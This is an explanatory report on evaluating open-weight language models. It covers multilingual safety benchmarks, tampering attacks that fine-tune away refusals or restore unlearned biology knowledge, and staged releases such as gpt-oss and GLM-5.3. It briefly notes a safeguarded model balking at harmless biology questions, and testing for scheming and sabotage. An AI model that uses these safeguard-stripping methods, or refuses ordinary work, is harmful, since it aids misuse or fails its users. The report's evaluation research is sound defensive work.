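In the example this is (0.068 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.95 − 1), which gives 2%. But the correction depends on accurate estimates. If the start-up put the specificity at 94% instead of 95%, it would calculate a rate of 0.9%, and at 96% it would get 3.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that error rates differ considerably between graders and datasets, and that such corrections can leave the result very uncertain.

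Graders are more accurate in some languages than in others, so the start-up would need a labelled sample for each of its 17 languages, and people who can read them. It would also have to measure how often the grader passes harmful answers and how often it flags harmless ones. The grader in the government test often passed harmful answers, which would make a model look safer than it is.

### Which gaps have closed

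Filters have improved a good deal since the Convening. Mozilla and Columbia later launched ROOST, which builds free safety software. ROOST reports that in 2025 it introduced Osprey, a tool for investigating incidents, and announced Coop, a system for reviewing content and reporting child abuse material. These tools help platforms deal with harmful content but don't test models.

ROOST also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model that applies whatever written policy the developer gives it. A bank and a games company can use the same model with different rules, which is close to what the Convening asked for. Participants had also wanted a practical "cookbook", and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) introduces one that explains how to write policies for this model. The model handles only text, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*.

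Multilingual benchmarks are no longer scarce, and even in 2024 they were less scarce than the proceedings imply. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) lists two from that year, MultiJail (3,150 prompts) and XSafety (about 28,000), which cover ten languages each. LinguaSafe followed in 2025, covering 12 languages and including some prompts that native speakers wrote from scratch. *BabelSafe* (2026) draws its tests from regional AI rules in their original languages, and *How I Aligned Your Model* covers up to 59 languages.

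Guard models for several languages also exist, including Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). But *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that guard models of every family did best in English and that their English scores did not carry over to those languages.

It is less clear how much the models themselves worsen outside English. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared English prompts with a larger set in four languages, a quarter of which was English. Across the 12 models that did not already have a perfect score, the average was only 0.03 lower on the larger set, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the drop in the other three languages was nearer 0.04. In the government test, results in the other languages were within roughly 10–15% of the English results, and both models handled privacy worse in English than in their best other language.

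Some models do much worse than these averages. In one of the two tests in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated prompts broke the safeguards of Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals. Llama failed most often in English, both in that test and on HarmBench, which is the opposite of what Gaikwad found. Different versions of Llama or different graders may explain the conflict, but the two teams used the same public prompts, so their disagreement supports the Convening's call for common standards.

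Progress on images and speech has been slower. By March 2026 MLCommons and its partners had written more than 7,000 text-and-image prompts from four places in Asia and planned a first release for that summer. MLCommons' *AILuminate Multimodal* still describes today's benchmarks as largely built for English text.

For agents, *MAPS* (2026) offers 805 tasks translated into eleven languages and reports that both performance and security declined outside English. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists a reliability standard for agents as work in progress.

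### What benchmark developers think of benchmarks

If a lack of shared benchmarks is holding back safety evaluation, the people who build benchmarks should find them useful. *Between Rigor and Reality* reports on interviews that Carnegie Mellon University researchers held with five benchmark builders between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry and one in academia, on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. The researchers did not choose them for any connection with open-weight models.

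All benchmarks of this kind depend on people agreeing which answers are harmful. The academic, who worked on mental health, had put expert raters through training and several rounds of labelling. He said even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm. He and one of the industry developers saw disagreement as a defect to fix. Another interviewee thought it was informative, because stereotypes differ around the world, and wanted benchmarks to record the whole range of opinion.

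Disagreement among human raters matters for the grading example above, where a one-point error in specificity roughly halved the corrected rate or raised it by half. If raters disagree about one answer in ten, no human-rated sample can establish the grader's error rates to within one point.

The interviewees also doubted that benchmark scores are a good guide to how models behave in use. They worried that published prompts end up in training data and that leading models all reach the top score. One said a prompt is valid only until its author shares it. He updates his benchmark regularly, but the other four had never updated theirs and had no plans to. One of them had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, never found out whether any developer used it, and so saw little reason to maintain it.

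The industry interviewees did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on red-teaming, user logs and feedback, which stay current with how people use a product. Developers that publish weights get such logs only from their own app or API, if they run one. They may therefore depend more than others on public benchmarks, which developers with better information seem to avoid. Five people recruited through professional contacts and social media cannot show how common this is, but their accounts suggest that money for maintaining existing benchmarks and finding out who uses them may do more good than money for new ones.

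### Users who remove the safeguards

Better filters and refusal tests do little about a user who runs the model without the filter and fine-tunes it to stop refusing. Even an excellent score in 59 languages applies only to the model before that fine-tuning.

The Convening's participants knew this and mostly set such users aside, concentrating on accidents and misuse by people with little skill rather than on skilled attackers. They thought the debate about openness focused on malicious people and overlooked casual abuse, premature deployment and the mistakes of well-meaning developers, which they said cause many of today's most pressing problems. They cited speech-to-text tools that added racial commentary and imaginary treatments to patients' records. These errors occurred without anyone removing a safeguard, and a good test on medical speech might have caught them.

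The proceedings contain no figures on how many users or harms are ordinary in this sense. Gao and colleagues found that about half of recorded AI incidents involved unreliable systems, which fits the claim. However, Gaikwad points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, and a count of incidents gives a garbled transcript the same weight as an attack that shuts down a hospital.

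Shared tools may well be the main thing missing for a start-up building a medical chatbot on someone else's weights. They would have helped Z.ai much less in deciding whether to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, because content filters and multilingual refusal tests do not measure what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

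## The case that existing tests measure the wrong thing

Some safety researchers think ordinary tests of open-weight models evaluate the wrong version, because the people most likely to do serious harm with a model can change it first. They consider this a more basic problem for developers than a shortage of tools.

This argument comes mostly from a fairly small circle of outside researchers, and the interviews and surveys described earlier barely mention it. Stephen Casper of MIT co-wrote four of the works discussed below, and several of his co-authors work at AISI. AISI calls testing a model's worst-case capabilities after hostile fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases".

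Published documents suggest that few developers had taken that step by late 2025. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that Meta gave neither methods nor results for its weapons evaluations of Llama, that Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 contained a brief test of harmful requests, and that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1. Casper and colleagues checked ten widely downloaded model families and found one exception, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

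### Why ordinary tests give a lower bound

The worst answer that testers get by prompting a model is only a lower bound on how badly it can behave, because a prompt they didn't try might produce something worse. They cannot try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) than particles in the known universe. The bound is even looser for an open-weight model, because an attacker can change the model as well as the prompt.

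Che and colleagues tested eight published methods for removing knowledge of hazardous biology from a model. They applied each method to copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then gave the copies WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score about 25%. The best copy from each method scored between 24% and 32%.

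The most effective of five prompt-based attacks raised those scores to only 27–39%. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that most of the biology knowledge was gone. But after the most effective of six kinds of tampering, seven of the eight copies scored 57–71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but it often had trouble writing fluently even before any attack.

A tampering evaluation also gives only a lower bound, because someone may later find a more effective modification, but in these experiments the bound was much tighter.

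### The quantity a developer needs

Before a release, a developer would like to know the highest score that anyone could get out of the model with the money, skill and data they have. This can be written as:

W(B) = the highest S(m) over all modifications m that cost at most B

Here B is the budget and S(m) is the model's score on a test of dangerous capability after modification m. Leaving the model unchanged counts as a modification that uses none of the budget, so W(B) is never lower than the released model's score. W(B) also never decreases as the budget grows.

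The attacker's budget matters because, as Casper and colleagues note, enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly say that its model had withstood an attack that used $10,000 and a month of a specialist's time, but there is no agreed standard for such a claim.

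Suppose a model scores 20% on a test of dangerous biology as released. With its refusals removed it scores 55%, and after further training on the subject it scores 60%. The best open-weight model already available scores 58% under the same treatment. Then:

- Safety gap: 55 − 20 = 35 points
- Margin over existing models: 60 − 58 = 2 points

Without the refusals, the model scored 35 points higher, and further training added another 5. W(B) is therefore at least 60%, three times the 20% that an ordinary test would show. But anyone who wants this capability can already get 58% from another model, so the marginal risk of the release looks small. A developer would make the model look too safe by publishing only the 20% score, and might make the release look too dangerous by publishing only the 35-point gap.

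The 2-point margin is unreliable, though. Both 60% and 58% are lower bounds, so the difference between them is not a bound on the true margin. If the testers spent a month on the new model and an afternoon on the old one, the old one might be capable of 65%. On a quiz of 400 questions, chance could also easily produce a 2-point difference. Small margins also add up. Ten releases that each beat the best previous model by 2 points would raise the available capability from 58% to 78%, although each developer could truthfully say its own release had added little.

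### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI built a free program that tests a model, removes its safeguards and tests it again. Ideally the program would give the model realistic dangerous requests and compare its answers with an expert's. The researchers knew of no benchmark that does this, and publishing one could help people who want to cause harm.

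They therefore measure knowledge and willingness separately. Knowledge is the share of WMDP questions the model answers correctly. Willingness is the share it complies with of 1,111 harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks. The product of the two is the model's "effective dangerous capability". The largest Llama model, for example, answered 85% of the biology questions correctly but complied with only 3% of the harmful biology requests, for a score of about 0.03 (0.85 × 0.03). After fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, it complied with 80%, and its score rose to 0.68.

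The table applies the same calculation to the researchers' published biology results. Rounding accounts for differences of 0.01.

| Model | As released | After fine-tuning on harmful examples | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
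| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The gap mostly widens with model size because larger models know more. Fine-tuning left their quiz scores almost unchanged, so the safeguards had been suppressing answers rather than removing knowledge. The gap dips for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model because the released version already complied with 18% of the biology requests.

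The smallest Qwen model had no safety gap. It already complied with 74% of the requests before fine-tuning, which only made it worse at everything. A small gap can therefore mean either that the safeguards are hard to remove or that the model has hardly any. Qwen's 1.5-billion model has a gap of 0.03, yet it scored higher as released than any Llama model in the table. A developer could eliminate the gap by never training the model to refuse. The gap is useful for judging safeguards, but deciding whether to release a model requires W(B) and the margin.

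The results also depend on how the testers remove the safeguards. With a second method, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 98% of the biology requests instead of 73%, and its gap grew from 0.53 to 0.73. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.81 with the second method, while the table lists 0.68 for the 405-billion-parameter model. That 0.68 is probably too low, because the researchers could not get the second method to work well on the largest model.

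Fine-tuning on harmless data can do as much damage. When the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50 examples with harmless answers, its compliance with harmful biology requests rose from 0% to 74%.

These scores are only a rough guide to real danger. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on WMDP-Bio. A model that knew no biology but used that trick and complied with every request would have an "effective dangerous capability" of 0.46. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that their measure may overestimate what a model can do if the model is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

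### Four problems of evaluation design

Casper and colleagues list four open problems with tampering evaluations, one of which is the lack of a common framework. Research groups use different attacks and measure the attacker's effort differently, in tokens, training steps, computing power or working time. Inventors of safeguards often report that their models resist thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but for safeguards added after training, independent testers have confirmed resistance to a few hundred steps at most.

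*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the newest attempt at a common framework, tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination. The researchers counted a modification only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that rule, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced a model whose general score had dropped from 59% to 18%. Such a model agrees to many requests but is probably too damaged to help much with them.

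Even with the rule, all 21 models scored above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of how compliant, specific and convincing their harmful answers are. Because a convincing answer can still be wrong, TamperBench's main results measure willingness more than dangerous knowledge, and they are not directly comparable with the Safety Gap Toolkit's.

Testers must also decide which modifications to try. Most research has focused on fine-tuning, but *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that safeguards designed to withstand it failed against changes that require fewer resources and no training. The study covered only three models, none larger than 9 billion parameters. If its result holds more widely, a developer who tests only fine-tuning will overestimate the resources an attacker needs. Some modifications also make a model more capable than its developer advertised, as in the increase from 55% to 60%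 in the example above. Casper and colleagues say that these hidden capabilities are poorly understood in open-weight models.

Third, many attacks may be redundant, but nobody knows which. Che and colleagues compared how well 11 attacks worked on 65 models and found that three factors explained 89% of the variation. Attacks tended to succeed or fail together, so testing a few well-chosen ones might be enough. But all 65 models were versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, and all the tests concerned biology, so the same few attacks might miss a weakness in a different model.

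Finally, there are thousands of modified models to test, and more appear every day. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to find the ones that break their rules. A good estimate of W(B) for the original model would help because it would cover every variant someone could make within the budget, though not one on which someone had spent far more.

### Why tests of durability mislead

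A developer might build safeguards meant to survive tampering and publish a test to prove that they do. Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, show how easily such a test can go wrong. They repeated the published evaluations of two safeguards, RepNoise and TAR. The original papers reported that RepNoise withstood fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples and that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps.

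Some of the safeguards' apparent strength was luck. The original evaluation of RepNoise always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three settings they tried, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one without the safeguard. They also reran three attacks that TAR had wholly or partly resisted in its original evaluation. In the worst of five runs, each attack raised the model's biology score from about 25% to more than 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. An attacker who fails once can try again, so a single failed attack is weak evidence that a safeguard works.

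The format of the questions also mattered. An early version of TAR scored no better than guessing when the testers used the standard quiz format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version did not have this weakness, but it was so cautious that it balked at harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues also trained that version on biology it was never meant to forget, and much of the "forgotten" knowledge came back, which could not have happened if the knowledge had really been gone.

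The TAR paper reported an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of these were variations on the same fine-tuning with the same dataset, and only two used a cheaper form of fine-tuning that got past the safeguard. To see what averaging does, suppose that 26 attacks left the score at 25% and two raised it to 60%. The average would be (26 × 25 + 2 × 60) ÷ 28, or 27.5%, which would make the safeguard look successful. But an attacker would use one of the two attacks that worked, so W(B) would be at least 60%.

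RepNoise and TAR are only two safeguards, but Hossain and colleagues later got similar results with seven. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities, though some helped against weaker attacks. When the researchers limited the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a safeguard called Booster kept Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score at 0.07, compared with 0.56 without it. A developer could reasonably claim that such a safeguard protects against accidental damage. Qi and colleagues ask developers to make such limited claims, repeat each attack with different random seeds, and emphasize the worst result more than the average.

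### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The best results so far come from the study by AISI, EleutherAI and Oxford mentioned earlier, in which O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous material from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might concern biological threats. In the stricter version, they dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, they used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge.

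The researchers then tried to teach the missing biology to the finished models, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of scientific text. This largely failed on the filtered models. The tenfold advantage over safeguards added after training comes from this test. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, because the filtered models had never learned it.

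Filtering did not stop models from answering well when testers gave them the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. An additional safeguard applied after training prevented this, but no combination of defences held when testers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A model that can search the web might find much of the missing information itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the information directly, so the model would add little. That seems too optimistic for material that takes expertise to find or understand, and Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of the question in large models.

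Filtering training data also does little to prevent bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works less well here because a model can be abusive without knowing any particular fact, whereas scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for narrow topics, and that one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective.

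Hacking may be the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. When Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, it may have removed the skill or merely suppressed it. Testing the model as released cannot show which happened, but a tampering evaluation could.

The experiment also does not show how much filtering would cost a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could cheaply run thousands more. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. Good data is probably much more expensive. The WMDP quiz and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce, and the researchers guess that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on material. If they are right, filtering greatly raises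 the budget an attacker needs, but they say nobody yet understands how data quality affects the attack.

### What the tests cost

The main practical objection to this kind of testing is the computing power it takes. TamperBench's main comparison implies 21 × 9 × 40, or 7,560, separate trials on models of at most 8 billion parameters. For models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, Hossain and colleagues ran fewer trials and only one or two kinds of attack. Kimi K3 is 350 times the size of TamperBench's 8-billion-parameter models. On a machine with eight high-end processors, the Safety Gap Toolkit can modify models of up to about 300 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of Kimi K3's size.

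A multiple-choice quiz is also cheap to repeat, unlike AISI's simulated attack on a company network. A developer testing 40 modified versions of a model would have to pay for the simulation 40 times.

Researchers reply that each attack takes little computation. Che and colleagues found that their tampering attacks needed less computation than the leading automated searches for harmful prompts, and that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 405-billion-parameter Llama model for 20 steps on a single eight-processor machine, although they had to write a separate program for it. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues needed 17 hours, but both times are tiny compared with the time it takes to train a large model.

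The definition of W(B) supports this reply. The developer can afford any modification that an attacker can afford within the budget, and the developer already has the machines and knows the model better. The developer has to look for the best attack while an attacker needs only one that works, but attackers must also pay for their search out of their budget. A developer who spends the same amount competently should therefore get a fair idea of what one attacker could achieve, though thousands of people sharing their results online would achieve more. To save money, the developer could use a cheap quiz to find the most dangerous version and run the expensive test only on that one.

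This answers the objection fairly well for companies like Alibaba or Moonshot, but much less well for a university group that wants to check those companies' claims, or for a start-up that has fine-tuned one of their largest models and cannot afford to repeat the fine-tuning 40 times.

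## The case that developers can test worst cases and release in stages

Some developers who publish weights think they can manage these barriers. They assume attackers will remove a model's refusals, so they do it themselves before release, measure what the model can then do, and compare it with models anyone can already download. If the result worries them, they can widen access in steps or withhold the weights. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Z.ai have each described a release that roughly followed this approach, and most of the evidence comes from their own reports.

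### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They wanted to know whether an attacker could push the model to the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

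They assumed a strong attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at practice tasks.

They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to answer questions using a web browser. They also had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into published laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It could search the web during these puzzles, except for sites that contained the solutions.

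The researchers compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical know-how (Tacit Knowledge) | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
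| Long answers about making biological threats (Gryphon Free Response) | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Failed experiments (TroubleshootingBench) | Lower | Clearly higher |

On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1-0528.

Fine-tuning for hacking raised the model's score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated networks without hints. The model failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with security knowledge, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance it.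 These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The TroubleshootingBench result deserves more weight than the near-ties. Biologists wrote the questions from protocols that they had used in the laboratory and that do not appear online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. gpt-oss beat the existing open-weight models on it even before the malicious fine-tuning, so on at least one demanding test, OpenAI gave the public a more capable model than it already had.

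The researchers lacked the capacity to repeat the whole fine-tuning procedure on every model, so they compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with ordinary versions of three open-weight rivals. This comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. Because that bias counts against OpenAI's own release, it makes the conclusion that the release adds little risk more believable.

The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. If gpt-oss scored lower than this version, that suggests it was below High. But because the public never had this version, the lower score does not show that attackers already had equally good help.

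Their estimate of gpt-oss's own worst case may also be too low. The reasons they give include small training sets, basic tools and a lack of examples involving previously unknown security flaws.

### What METR could check

OpenAI asked outsiders to comment on the study while there was still time to change it. One of them, METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and early results from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had tried the method. METR did not test gpt-oss, and OpenAI did not ask it whether to release the weights.

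OpenAI also limited the kind of advice it wanted. A recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, help to draw out dangerous capabilities or add a test, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations and later counted how many OpenAI had carried out:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways of drawing out capabilities | 7 | 5 |
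| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI's model card gives the total as nine. The discrepancy matters less than the small number of additional tests. METR had marked only one of those six as urgent, though, and OpenAI ran it.

That urgent test was a check on ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. The ProtocolQA result could therefore decide whether a model counted as High. The outside review improved the study. An earlier version of the test had overstated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also added the protocols with deliberate errors to the training data, as METR had urgently requested.

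OpenAI did not say what score would have stopped the release. METR asked for clear criteria for High capability, and OpenAI replied that it uses "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Fixing a threshold in advance stops a developer from moving it after seeing the results, but outsiders cannot confirm that a secret threshold was fixed in advance. METR suggests that developers could at least share their thresholds with external reviewers before the tests begin.

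METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to threshold-related differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says it did not change its conclusions.

METR also notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with more resources than the study assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights. Anyone could then download those weights and benefit from the retraining without paying for it.

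### Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American start-up much younger than OpenAI, used a similar procedure a year later. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, explains why the company released the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

The company's internal tests covered dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, including whether the models could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also covered ordinary harmful requests, misuse of tools by agents, and harmful prompts that combined text, images and audio in 17 languages. The company paired these combined prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, which helps reveal whether a model refuses too much. It reports results in line with those of other open-weight models.

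Four outside organisations received early access:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse and breaches of the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide |
| FAR.AI | Help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness that a test is under way |

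The company said that none of them found capabilities that would add meaningfully to the risk from existing open-weight models, or meaningfully weaker safeguards.

Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests on weapons and hacking. These "helpful-only" variants remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

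This was a less demanding test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes it as a study of worst-case capabilities, but mentions only training the variants to comply. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology, and attributed the model's gains partly to that training. Testing a helpful-only variant would not show how much such training could add.

The post also contains no scores and does not name the comparison models, so readers have to trust the company's summary. Still, the outside testers had access to the model itself, unlike METR in its review.

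Thinking Machines accepts that equal test scores are not enough to judge a model's risk, and it also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use. For stronger models, it proposes several stages between keeping a model closed and releasing its weights. A company could begin with a small group of API users, then open a monitored API to everyone. It could also let users fine-tune the model on the company's servers, where it can watch for abuse and withdraw access. Vetted safety researchers could examine the weights before they are released to the public. Thinking Machines sells such a fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in that stage, although the technical argument for it is sound.

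The company says it does not yet have the rules it needs for moving from one stage to the next. It lists four open questions: what evidence should justify wider access, how to allow for uncertainty, what change in a model should halt the process, and how to measure whether the rest of society is ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping.

### A framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI

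The framework by Z.ai and Concordia AI is a partial step towards such rules. Tse and colleagues started with an existing framework for frontier models in general, which Concordia had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and looked for the procedures in it that depend on controlling deployment.

The general framework manages medium-risk models mainly by checking users' identities, filtering requests and answers at the API, and supervising where and how customers use the model. All three fail once the weights are public. Reliable labelling of AI-generated content also fails, because users who run a model themselves can leave out the watermark. The framework offers only partial substitutes for monitoring after release. A developer can study abuse of similar closed models, inspect modified versions that people share publicly, and exchange incident reports with other companies.

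Developers must therefore make more of the decision beforehand. Tse and colleagues ask them to consider four things when they set a risk threshold:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will use the model, under what rules and with what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. The possible attackers range from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to organisations with resources like the developer's own.
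- **Enabling capability:** what a well-resourced person could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, as opposed to what it does as released.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better network security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

A model crosses the threshold when the risk from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. Open-weight models should cross it at a lower capability than closed ones, because more people can modify them and nobody can supervise every use. Attackers can also help one another. If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users need no special skill to use it.

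Including resilience makes sense but is awkward for a model that people can download anywhere. The same model might be tolerable in a country whose hospitals update their software within days and very harmful in one whose hospitals take years. A cautious developer would have to plan for the second country, which could rule out many releases.

The framework then sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer should do |
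|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after malicious fine-tuning | Publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, restrict access to approved users, or offer an API while still evaluating the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

A developer who learns after publishing a model that it belongs in the red zone can only help others defend themselves. The framework has no formula for combining the four considerations. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement and expect developers with different attitudes to risk to reach different conclusions about the same model. METR found this kind of answer unsatisfactory when OpenAI gave it.

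### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai had already tried a staged release with GLM-5.3, announcing the model on 14 August 2026 but withholding the weights. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the surprise was how much the model also improved at exploiting them.

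Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, and other customers then gained access through Z.ai's services. The weights followed on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). For this sequence, the framework cites only Z.ai's announcement from 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, but his claim is easy to check and nobody seems to have produced an earlier example.

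It is less clear what the delay achieved. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and an attacker can remove them with further training. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modify and use the model.

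Z.ai says it spent the two weeks on a comprehensive safety evaluation. Its model card reports scores on hacking benchmarks but no refusal rates or tampering evaluation, so readers cannot tell what the company would have considered too dangerous to publish.

According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the GLM-5.3 licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service to others. That may cover the largest cloud companies, but it would not cover a criminal group running the model on its own machines, and such a group would not comply anyway.

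The strongest argument for the delay is that it gave security partners a head start. Two weeks is enough to find many flaws and fix some of them, but it may not be enough for users to install the fixes. The Firefox test described earlier has since shown that GLM-5.3 can turn patches into working attacks before the patches reach users.

### What comparison with existing models can show

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and the framework all rely on marginal risk, and in its simplest form the argument is hard to fault. An attacker who can choose among several models will use the best one. If a new model is no better for the attacker's purpose than one already available, withholding it deprives everyone else of the model without hindering the attacker.

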